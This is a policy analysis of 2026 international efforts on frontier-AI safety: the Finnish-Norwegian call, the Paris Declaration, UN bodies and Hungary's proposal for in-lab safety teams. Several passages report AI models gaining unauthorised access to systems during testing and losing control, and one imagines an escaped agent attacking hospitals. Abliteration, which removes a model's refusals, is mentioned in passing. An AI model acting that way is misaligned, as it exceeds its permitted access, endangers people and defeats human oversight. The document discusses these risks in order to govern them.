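- **EU member states:** Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Prime Minister Kristen Michal (Estonia), President Alexander Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo (Finland), Chancellor Friedrich Merz (Germany), Prime Minister Micheál Martin (Ireland), President Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Prime Minister Rob Jetten (the Netherlands) and Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez (Spain).
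- **European Commission:** President Ursula von der Leyen.
- **Other members of the Council of Europe:** Prime Minister Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), President Maia Sandu (Moldova), Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway) and Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan (Türkiye).
- **Other countries:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese (Australia), Foreign Minister Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Prime Minister Mark Carney (Canada), President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), President William Ruto (Kenya), Prime Minister Lawrence Wong (Singapore), President Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) and Foreign Minister Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates).

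Twenty-one national leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed the call, as did von der Leyen, whose signature does not necessarily commit the EU. DCNews reported 22 countries on 21 September, but that is the number of signatories. Stanciuc reported 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September, probably because Finland signed twice. Nine more countries joined soon after the launch, according to *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong : AI incident reporting is one way*, published by The Independent Singapore at the end of October. That brought the total to 29 countries.

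Only eight of the EU's 27 member states were on the launch list. France, Italy and Poland were missing, although the AI Act already binds all three to rules stricter than anything in the call. Outside the EU, the most important absences are the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Five of the ten founding members of the institutes' testing network signed (Australia, Canada, the Commission, Kenya and Singapore), but the United Kingdom and the United States, whose institutes have the most experience of testing unreleased models, did not.

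The American government's public statements make its reasons fairly clear. Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI, according to Reporter.gr. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that rapid progress in AI did not justify restricting it through new global governance structures.

Britain and France may have preferred their own initiatives. According to Stanciuc, British prime minister Andy Burnham said in the week of the launch that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. France was bringing AI to the Security Council at the time and published its own declaration in November. Neither government appears to have rejected the call's aims.

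Britain did not sign the call at its launch but has since moved closer to it. On 12 November its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, met Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation. They agreed to look for ways for British and Norwegian initiatives to reinforce international cooperation, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain's institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, are also to share methods for testing models. The ministers committed only to "explore" these steps, but the two testing bodies can start work together without waiting for a new institution.

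### The meeting of 28 October

Støre and Stubb held an online meeting on 28 October with leaders from 31 countries. Not all participants were heads of government. Romania, for example, sent its foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu.

Afterwards the two hosts issued a joint statement. Støre said there was a consensus that governments cannot ignore the warnings about possible risks, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, which cites the Norwegian government's website. Experts from interested countries would study how to make the use of AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania offered to share its experience in thematic groups.

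The subject of the call may be widening. Romania's foreign ministry emphasised cyberattacks, disinformation and military uses of AI, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). All three are real concerns, but disinformation and military uses go well beyond the September text. The AI summits lost much of their focus on frontier safety as their agenda widened in the same way.

Singapore made the most practical suggestion. In a post quoted by The Independent Singapore, Lawrence Wong proposed that governments, businesses and other organisations that use frontier models share lessons from both serious failures and near misses. He compared AI with international aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Interested countries would start with a pilot to develop and test secure ways of sharing this information, and move to a wider framework if it worked.

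The pilot scheme would cover near misses that fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Aviation also offers a model for encouraging people to report them. In the United States, pilots and controllers report near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the authority that could take away their licences. The AI Office has the same problem, because it can fine developers. If another body collected the reports and circulated only the lessons, the scheme might gather more information and would raise fewer confidentiality problems.

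Wong's plan was still a proposal in early December. It does not need the American or Chinese government to take part, though it would be much less useful without the developers based in those countries.

### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

The call could build on two existing UN bodies for AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. According to the UN, they originated with an advisory body that appealed for global governance of AI in 2023 and with the Global Digital Compact that states adopted in 2024.

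The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It assesses the evidence and reports every year, but it does not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses. In June 2026 it warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. On the day Støre and Stubb launched their call, it released a brief on AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call and the brief. He encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes, to work with the panel.

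He had a practical reason for the invitation, since the companies that have seen their models misbehave hold most of the evidence about loss of control. The panel cannot compel them to share it. Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report is in much the same position, and the two overlap a good deal. But the panel has the advantage of answering to an assembly in which nearly every state has a seat. If an institution ever has to define capability thresholds, governments that had no part in the AI summits may find a UN panel's advice easier to accept. The panel can only advise, however, and governments would still have to agree on a threshold.

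They could begin to discuss one at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society but does not make binding rules. The UN General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

In April 2026 the EU and its member states told the General Assembly what they wanted from the Dialogue, according to The Brussels Times. Their main concern was to keep international rules from splitting into competing systems. They asked that the Dialogue recognise existing initiatives in an "interoperable and compatible" way. They also wanted less time for plenary speeches and more for sessions with outside experts.

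The EU has an interest in this request because recognition of the AI Act in the Dialogue would make it harder for a weaker global standard to displace the Act. Other countries could object that compatibility favours whoever legislated first. The request still makes sense for developers, who would otherwise have to run similar tests twice and report the same incident in different forms.

Frontier safety competes with many other subjects for attention in the Dialogue. The EU's own list of possible subjects included safety and security, but also children's rights, gender equality, languages, the environment and the digital divide. Many UN members care more about getting access to AI than about controlling it. With such a wide agenda, the Dialogue is a good place to win support for an institution, but probably not the place to design its inspections.

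### The Security Council and the summit in Barbados

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state. It discussed AI, a subject France had pressed for, on 23 September, two days after the call was launched. OpenAI's Sam Altman said at the UN that day that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and evaluation systems to track global progress in AI, according to Reporter.gr.

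The ban would overlap with existing international law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to pass laws to keep them from terrorists and other private groups (resolution 1540). Neither provides for inspectors, so Amodei's proposal on evaluation could add more than the ban itself. The Security Council could also create a worldwide duty on frontier AI in a single vote, as it did in 2004, without years of ratification. However, any of its five permanent members could veto this, and none of them was on the call's launch list.

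The call sets no deadline, but Guterres has since proposed one. In November, at a special summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, he asked member states to draw up within the next year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. The summit was not meant to produce a treaty. According to Mediafax, Gill said the framework should help each country develop its own ways of assessing and managing risks. This would be a much looser arrangement than an institution with powers of verification. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year and said he would recommend the subject to his successor.

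### Is the call worth anything without Washington and Beijing?

According to Reporter.gr, many analysts say a global standard-setter would have little effect without American and Chinese support. The countries pushing hardest for controls mostly use frontier AI rather than build it. Founding an institution would not by itself give them the right to inspect any leading American laboratory.

Stubb answers that both powers will come to see guardrails as in their own interest. He may be right, but neither had joined by the end of October. A better reply is that some of the measures proposed in the call can start without them. Its signatories can pool testing capacity, agree on what counts as an incident and write standards for models sold in their own markets. They include the president of the Commission, which already has powers over any company that sells a frontier model in the EU. American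 developers have also asked for global rules, so some might cooperate with evaluators abroad even if their government did not. But a company can withdraw when cooperation becomes inconvenient, so full verification still needs the governments that can compel companies to cooperate.

Other doubts concern the evidence. Anews reports that Norwegian AI researchers disagree about the specific risks and the pace of development, and Støre's comparison with arms companies relies heavily on executives' warnings. But the call also cites models that have already gained access to systems without permission, and testing and incident reports are reasonable responses to that even if the executives' worst forecasts are wrong.

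On the day of the launch, an interviewer for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Micaelsen what an appeal changes. He acknowledged that the question was reasonable, but said governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they have, because a few companies in a few countries control frontier research. That is a fair reason to try, but ten weeks later the call had brought only more signatures, a meeting and a plan for experts to study the options, with no commitment that would noticeably affect developers.

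## The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the launch of the Finnish and Norwegian call, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads, researchers and campaigners, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting ended with a declaration that others can join. The Élysée calls it the "Paris Call" (*Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel*, 2026), while the Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration. It is separate from the broader declaration of the February 2025 Paris summit.

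The Paris Declaration is new in that companies and governments signed the same document. The French presidency presented it as the first text to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). That is generous, since 16 companies had already made joint promises in Seoul in 2024.

The Paris meeting followed up a lunch at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. At the lunch, Sam Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and analyse risks impartially, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that France tried in September and October to set up a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents, but the United States would not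 join. The Paris meeting allowed France to go ahead with those who were willing.

### Commit, recognise, explore

The declaration makes three broad commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. In the text published by Government.nl, however, only some clauses contain promises. Others just acknowledge that a subject matters, and one goes no further than considering whether to act.

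| Verb | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| Commit or agree | All signatories | Set up a common framework for evaluation and risk management; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a shared public repository; ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Commit | Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation, with several qualifications; build in ways to shut models down |
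| Commit | Governments | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Recognise or acknowledge | Governments | The need for clear legal responsibility after large-scale damage |
| Recognise or acknowledge | Developers | The risk that people remove a model's safeguards; the importance of internal risk management |
| Recognise | All signatories | The value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information about them |
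| Explore | All signatories | Whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help |

None of these verbs creates a legal duty, so the difference between them is political. Journalists and voters can ask a government that committed to a whistleblower channel whether it has set one up, but a government that recognised the need for liability rules has not, strictly speaking, promised to introduce any.

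### A common framework and a shared repository

The common framework is supposed to include technical standards and testing methods that keep pace with the models. Signatories want testers to focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also see a role for the international network of safety institutes in making results easier to compare, but they cannot direct its work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten network members, of which only Canada and France are confirmed signatories of the declaration.

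The repository could hold testing protocols, benchmarks, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. Each developer describes the dangers of its models in its own way. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* points out that a standard format would be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often issue. Publishing the protocols may be more useful than publishing the scores, because the institutes' joint exercises showed that small differences in how a test is set up can change the result.

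The promise covers only "non-sensitive" findings, which the signatories did not define, so whoever holds the results will presumably decide which findings qualify. Governments most need findings about biological weapons or hacking, but there are good reasons not to post these online. The signatories could have promised to exchange them in confidence, but only recognised that networks can make results "more comparable and accessible" across regions.

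### What developers promised

According to the French presidency's summary, as reported by ABC Color, developers are to inform the public about the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. The English text of the declaration does not specify who should receive this information, how detailed it should be or when it is due. Because the disclosure covers only known risks, a developer that has never looked for a particular risk has nothing to disclose about it.

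**Independent evaluation.** The developers promise to support outside evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence also qualifies their support, which should be "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

The clause can be read as letting developers comply by continuing what they already do. Suppose a company lets one outside group test each finished model for a week, with the model's safeguards switched on. It could refuse requests for earlier access, more time or a version without safeguards on the grounds that these would not be consistent with its existing practices. A company that has never allowed outside testing could refuse all such testing for the same reason.

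Some of this wording is defensible. Several developers have agreements with the British and American institutes and would not want a declaration to disrupt them. But the signatories could have protected those agreements by treating them as a minimum.

A company may be unable to keep this promise even if it wants to. According to KSAT, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in June to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company took the models offline. A similar order would shut out evaluators in Paris or Ottawa, regardless of what Anthropic had signed.

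The pledge with the fewest qualifications in the Declaration is to "implement fail-safe mechanisms" that can restrict, pause or shut down a model. It expressly covers training and internal use, the stages where it is least clear whether the AI Act applies.

The pledge applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it does not cover downloaded copies of a model. This is an important gap because Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish weights and Hugging Face distributes them. Developers also promised to have a shutdown mechanism but did not agree on any event that would require them to use it. The Paris text mentions the Seoul commitments as earlier work but does not repeat the promise in them to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

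**Open weights and internal governance.** Developers acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. In the same clause they stress the benefits of publishing weights for research and safety, but they make no specific commitment to address the risk. They are also "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight, which doesn't oblige them to complete one.

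### National standards and the missing AI Act

The most demanding clause on paper commits all signatories to ensuring "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". It applies throughout a model's life and includes official oversight and independent third-party evaluation, without the qualifications in the developers' own pledge.

How much this requires of a company depends on where it operates. If a country's authorities have set no standards for frontier models, a company there has nothing to comply with. But the word "recognized" allows a government to endorse standards written abroad or by a private body, even weak ones, so a small country could take part without drafting its own.

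The declaration does not mention the AI Act, although three of its signatories are EU member states. Its preamble does mention the G7's Hiroshima process (a set of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, begun in 2023), the Seoul commitments, the Évian meeting, the UN Security Council's session in September and the Finnish and Norwegian call. Perhaps the drafters wanted to avoid favouring one jurisdiction's law in a text they hoped others would join. The phrase "national authorities" also fits the EU badly, because frontier models there are supervised by the Commission, which is not a national authority. A sensible reader would take the phrase to include the Commission anyway, but the drafters could easily have written "competent authorities".

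Governments promised less on liability. They recognised that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The declaration says this would protect the people affected and give companies legal certainty. These aims can conflict. For example, a cap on the compensation companies have to pay would give them much more certainty but leave some victims without full payment.

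### Incidents and whistleblowers

The third commitment, on information sharing and early warning, covers more kinds of event than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Signatories want timely information on serious cyber incidents, on incidents in which someone loses control of an AI system, and on "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses. Information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two.

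The practical steps are much weaker than this list suggests. Signatories only recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and classifying incidents in the same way. Without a shared classification, one company may report a problem as a serious incident while another records it as an ordinary bug. The declaration sets no reporting deadline and does not specify who should receive the reports.

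A new international mechanism is even further off, since the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Singapore's plan for a pilot scheme on near misses, published less than two weeks earlier, was more specific.

The governments' clearest promise is to offer secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, meaning employees and others who have reasonable grounds to worry about systemic risks. These people should not have to fear legal or professional retaliation. Each government can keep this promise without waiting for an international body.

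The protection will be weakest in the United States, where it would matter most, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and the US government did not sign. French or Canadian officials could receive a report from an American engineer, but they could hardly stop her employer from dismissing her. Developers recognise the importance of reporting lines that protect their researchers, but this falls short of a promise to create them.

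### Who signed

The Canadian prime minister's office published a list of signatories on 9 November, and the Turkish newspaper Sabah (2026) reproduces it. The Dutch government published a different list on 10 November.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
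| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | The same companies without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI | None |

The Canadian list is almost certainly right about the states. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, confirmed on 10 November that his government had not joined the text, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). The official British account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), describes Andy Burnham joining a call but does not mention a signature. The nine states on the Dutch list are France and the eight countries whose leaders took part, so somebody may have copied the list of participants. The confusion spread to Global News, which counted Japan among the first governments to endorse the text.

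Five of the six governments on the Canadian list had been among the first to sign the Finnish and Norwegian call, and France was the only addition. The Paris meeting therefore did little to widen the group of governments that want controls on frontier AI, and its main achievement was to bring in companies.

The European Commission did not sign and does not seem to have taken part. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists no official EU representatives among the participants. By early December, the Commission had not announced a later signature either. Ursula von der Leyen went to the Élysée on 2 December, but HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii* describes a meeting about investment in European AI and reports no step on the declaration. Germany, which had signed in September, is also missing from both lists.

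Under the declaration, Finland, France and the Netherlands have promised to help build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, but the AI Office, which evaluates those models under EU law, has not.

Among the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic matter most because they train some of the world's most capable models. Several others work on something else, such as Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs, which is best known for generating images. Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon and the Chinese developers are absent. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Meta's Alexandr Wang had attended the lunch in Évian, so their companies at least knew of the French effort. Google's absence makes little difference in the EU, where it has signed the Code of Practice, but it matters more in Canada or Norway, which cannot rely on the AI Act.

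### What France, Britain and Japan wanted

Macron announced on the day that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, sharing of alerts, and accountability for developers. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces his post. His claim is overstated if "everyone" means everyone at the meeting, because Japan declined to sign and Britain apparently did too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part but did not sign for the United States.

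Burnham stressed AI's potential in treating cancer and dementia as well as its risks, and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. His government did not publicly explain why it did not sign. It is unlikely to have objected to the substance, since the principles Burnham proposed for the G20 on 30 November included prompt incident reporting and checks by independent experts, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He may have preferred to wait and have Britain sign a text of its own.

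Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi described loss of control as a cross-border security problem. She argued that governments could make frontier AI safe in various ways, including different forms of oversight, and should discuss them further. She promoted the Hiroshima process, which Japan had led, and offered to cooperate on risk assessment. Kihara said the next day that Japan should not prejudge any approach at this stage.

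France's invitation reached Tokyo only late in the previous week, according to Jiji Press' *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け*. Kihara mentioned this when explaining why Takaichi attended, not why Japan didn't sign, but a few days is little time to clear a text that promises new evaluation rules and legal channels. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* reports that Takaichi also wants to host an AI summit of her own soon.

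### Reception and follow-up

The declaration contains no timetable or sanctions, and Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement had none either. The declaration also does not make anyone responsible for the repository or schedule a meeting to review progress. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, had a deadline, so outsiders could check which companies had met it.

Civil society groups were divided. Stanciuc reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. SaferAI, which had given low scores to the companies' own safety frameworks, signed it, as did LawZero, a research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio. Both positions are reasonable, because an organisation can consider the text insufficient and still sign early to help design the common framework.

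Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the content and that "this is what we need". He objected that such promises fail without regulators to follow them up, as earlier ones had. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* raised a similar doubt about enforcement and questioned how much the text could achieve without the American and Chinese governments.

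Martin-Bariteau's objection is strongest in Canada, which has no equivalent of the AI Act. In the EU, the AI Office can already require much of what the developers promised, at least for models on the European market. But it cannot enforce the declaration itself, and the pledge to build shutdown mechanisms into training goes beyond what it can clearly require, so everyone has to trust the companies to keep that pledge.

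By early December, no signatory had announced a draft of the framework, a host for the repository or a date for another meeting. France planned to raise its working group again with the other G7 countries that month. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that she would pursue the subject in Europe, with help from France's AI safety institute and Inria, the country's public computing research institute.

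## Hungary's paper and the debate among EU governments

In October 2026 Hungary circulated a non-paper (an informal discussion document, not a formal proposal) on frontier AI safety. Hungary wants outside experts in the laboratories while companies are still developing their models, and wants some of them to have the power to stop the work. Neither the Finnish and Norwegian call nor the Paris Declaration goes that far.

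The full text is hard to find, so most of what is publicly known about it comes from two accounts. One is a report by Politico, which saw the document, and Calea Europeana's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* relays that report. The other is from Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, who described the paper to the news agency MTI on 1 December, according to the Hungarian news site 444. He said it was meant to start an international dialogue on regulating AI more effectively, and that governments had to go beyond studies and ministerial declarations. Together the accounts describe three proposals, with hardly any legal detail.

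### A safety team that could stop a model

The Frontier AI Safety Team, or FAST, would consist of experts from the EU. They could join a project while the company was still developing and testing the model, and assess its risks. If they judged the model too risky, they could slow or stop its development.

The timing is the best part of the idea, because the summer's break-ins happened during testing, but it is also the hardest to fit into EU law. Because of the AI Act's research exclusion, the team would probably need either an amendment to the Act or the company's consent.

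Tanács's account suggests that the experts would decide when to intervene. But since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has restricted how much discretion the EU's institutions can hand to other bodies. In 2014 it allowed the EU's financial markets authority to ban short selling in emergencies (C-270/12), because the legislation set precise conditions for a ban. Legislators would struggle to write equally precise conditions for deciding that an unfinished model is too dangerous. The arrangement would be legally safer if the team advised and the Commission decided, as the Commission already does on withdrawing a model from the market. FAST would then closely resemble a field staff for the AI Office.

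Even with a sound legal basis, the team would have few laboratories to visit in Europe. EU officials could work inside a laboratory in California only if the company let them in and the American government did not object.

The EU can influence foreign companies because it controls access to its market. In 2001 the Commission blocked the merger of General Electric and Honeywell, two American companies, after the US authorities had accepted it with conditions. Drug manufacturers in Asia let inspectors from EU countries into their factories because they want to supply European patients. The EU could similarly require any company selling a frontier model in Europe to give FAST access to its laboratory.

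This would work only for models that a company wanted to sell in the EU, not for those it kept in-house or sold elsewhere. A stop order would be even weaker, because the Commission could not halt a training run outside the EU, such as one in Texas, although it could keep the finished model off the European market.

### Evaluators with security clearance

Hungary also wants a team of independent evaluators, vetted in advance and with security clearance, who could anticipate incidents. Laboratories would have to accept their presence, according to Newsbomb. It is unclear whether these evaluators would belong to FAST or form a separate group.

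Companies reasonably object that an evaluator inside a laboratory might see a model's weights or a test result on biological weapons, both of which a foreign intelligence service would like to have. Requiring evaluators to hold security clearance addresses this objection. But in the EU, national authorities grant clearances, even to people who handle the EU's own classified documents, so the 27 governments would have considerable influence over who could serve.

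The US government would not necessarily accept a security clearance issued by France or Hungary. The EU and the United States have had an agreement since 2007 to protect classified information they give each other, but it does not cover a private company's models. In June, an American order kept foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's newest models, and a clearance by itself would not have exempted a European evaluator.

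Companies may grant some access voluntarily. Tanács pointed out that Dario Amodei's latest essay also proposes bringing independent outside experts into development and testing, but he does not think company promises are enough and wants governments to take over such initiatives. The main practical difference is that companies can choose their evaluators and end the arrangement when they like if access is voluntary, but could do neither if the law required it.

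### National contact points

The third proposal, the least ambitious of the three and the easiest to carry out, is a network of national contact points for cases in which a provider loses control of its model. The contact points would receive warnings and pass them on but would have no power over the provider, so a developer outside the EU could use the network too.

If an escaped AI agent were attacking hospitals in several countries, their governments would need to know within hours. Incident reports under the AI Act go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, but the Act does not create an emergency line between governments. EU cybersecurity law already requires each member state to name a single point of contact, and governments could have the same office handle AI emergencies.

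By early November, Hungary and 15 other member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming an authority to enforce the AI Act, according to the Armenian site Mitk.am. Ten of the 16 had made a provisional choice, but Hungary, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and Slovakia had made none. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the states that were late. Contact points may still be worthwhile, but a warning network is of little use in a country where nobody is responsible for responding to warnings.

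### The Commission's position since September

The Commission had been talking about international cooperation for some weeks before Hungary's paper. On 11 September the Commission's Henna Virkkunen called for global rules on AI. She noted that EU law already requires companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to assess and limit the risk of losing control of a model, but that this requirement "does not apply at a global level", according to Reporter.gr. Four days later Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who leads the European Parliament's work on AI legislation, urged the Commission to push for global cooperation. He told Euronews that Europe needed both the United States and China.

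In her State of the Union speech to the Parliament on 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen promised to invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She also called for international cooperation on testing and evaluating frontier models. She wanted to work with like-minded countries, including Canada and the United Kingdom, according to Ancsy's *Egyeztetést kezdeményezett a mesterséges intelligencia fejlesztésének lassítására Ursula von der Leyen* (2026).

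This offered help to companies that wanted to slow down but put no pressure on the others. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed a slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, since it faces heavy liability if they cause harm. The day after the speech, Euronews published *Az EU csak álmodik az MI-fékezésről von der Leyen ígérete ellenére* ("The EU is only dreaming of braking AI despite von der Leyen's promise", 2026).

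The Commission could help companies that want to slow AI development together by explaining in advance what kind of joint pause it would accept. It enforces Article 101 TFEU, which bans agreements between competitors that limit production, investment or technical development, unless the benefits justify an exemption. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, they would risk breaking this rule.

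The AI Board was due to meet in the same week. The draft agenda that Politico saw included updates on EU and international AI policy and a technical briefing on the recent incidents. A diplomat expected the discussion of global cooperation to focus on the G7, the G20 and the UN. This suggests the Commission and the member states were looking mainly to existing forums. The Board's role is advisory, so it could not have started treaty talks.

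By October Virkkunen was stressing what the EU could do by itself. She said it had enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control, and that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. The Commission was then reviewing companies' replies to its requests for information, some of which had gone to Chinese firms. Her claims are more convincing for models on sale in Europe than for those still being tested abroad, and her September point about the lack of global rules was stronger.

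### The Finnish and Estonian letter and the Dublin meeting

Shortly before EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, Finland and Estonia sent a letter, which Politico also saw, asking for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents. According to Calea Europeană, they also argued that the EU needs an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and their risks.

Both countries had signed the September call, but in this letter they gave at least as much attention to industry. They wrote that the EU "can still compete" at the frontier if it mobilises capital and computing power. They wanted investment in European frontier models to be an economic priority and the basis of Europe's influence over the future of AI.

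Their incident plan would be much easier to adopt than FAST. It would prepare governments to respond to a model that had already escaped, wherever its developer was based, and it would not require anyone to enter a laboratory. Without that access, it would do little to prevent an escape. Hungary's contact points would fit well into the plan.

The Dublin meeting was the European Council's first in-depth discussion of AI. Safety was on the agenda, but António Costa, the European Council's president, had written in his invitation that the main theme would be how to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese technology. The leaders heard from both sides of the debate, with talks by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI and who often warns of its dangers, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI.

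Most of what von der Leyen announced afterwards concerned industry, according to The Brussels Times. The EU is mobilising about €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", which are large computing centres for training and running models. She estimated that "tech sovereignty" would need at least €500 billion in investment and promised a proposal on financing. The newspaper does not mention any decision on the incident plan or Hungary's paper. The meeting was informal, so the leaders would not have adopted formal conclusions in any case.

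The industrial plans have also been delayed. In late October, the agency in charge of the gigafactories postponed for a second time the deadline for consortia to express interest, because governments needed longer to arrange their budgets and commit money.

### The ministers' meeting of 1 December

The digital ministers met in Brussels the day after Amodei published his essay. Tanács told Politico that if the head of even one frontier laboratory publishes such a text, governments have to act. He wanted the EU to take a common position and promote an international agreement. He told MTI that European countries would be far more effective acting together than separately.

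Other ministers supported international cooperation but were less specific. The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said Europe must play an important part in creating a framework, and rejected the view held in some parts of the world that AI safety is none of Europe's business. Liisa-Ly Pakosta of Estonia called for a "global understanding" of new risks such as AI-driven propaganda and autonomous weapons. Including these would take the talks well beyond frontier safety, and weapons fall largely outside the AI Act. Of the ministers cited by UA.News, only Tanács clearly asked for an agreement, although the outlet reported that ministers had called for a global pact.

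An international agreement could cover foreign laboratories that the AI Act cannot reliably reach, but supporters of such an agreement have not yet explained why the laboratories' home governments would accept it. The EU can offer access to its market and its experience of regulation, but it has few frontier models of its own to submit to the same inspections.

**European models first.** Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that governments should take OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls to slow down seriously, but he did not think the decision was Europe's to make while it was still trying to catch up. The day before, Jim Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, had warned that Europe had little time left (Euronews, *EU-ipari AI-megbízott*, 2026).

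Some governments also worry that the EU already regulates too much. Magyar Nemzet's *Elszabadult MI-modell és titkos kínai paktumok kényszeríthetik térdre az EU-t* (2026) reported in July that the Swedish and Belgian prime ministers had asked for parts of the EU's AI rules to be delayed or reviewed, and that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had won exemptions for German industry. Merz still signed the September call, so a government can want both lighter rules for factory software and stricter control of frontier models.

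Wildberger is right that a country with frontier laboratories has more say over how fast they work. But the gigafactories do not yet exist, catching up could take years, and the risks that worry other ministers come from models that American companies are training now. Catching up and managing these risks can also support each other, since independent testers need chips too. The Greek minister's proposal to open the EU's public computing centres to the AI Office would use the same investment for both.

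Anthropic had just announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards which governments are adopting to protect data and software updates from future quantum computers. UA.News describes the flaws as theoretical. Virkkunen said the announcement showed that Europe must be extremely strong in cybersecurity, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, said legislation was not a solution and asked for more investment and an automatic response to such threats.

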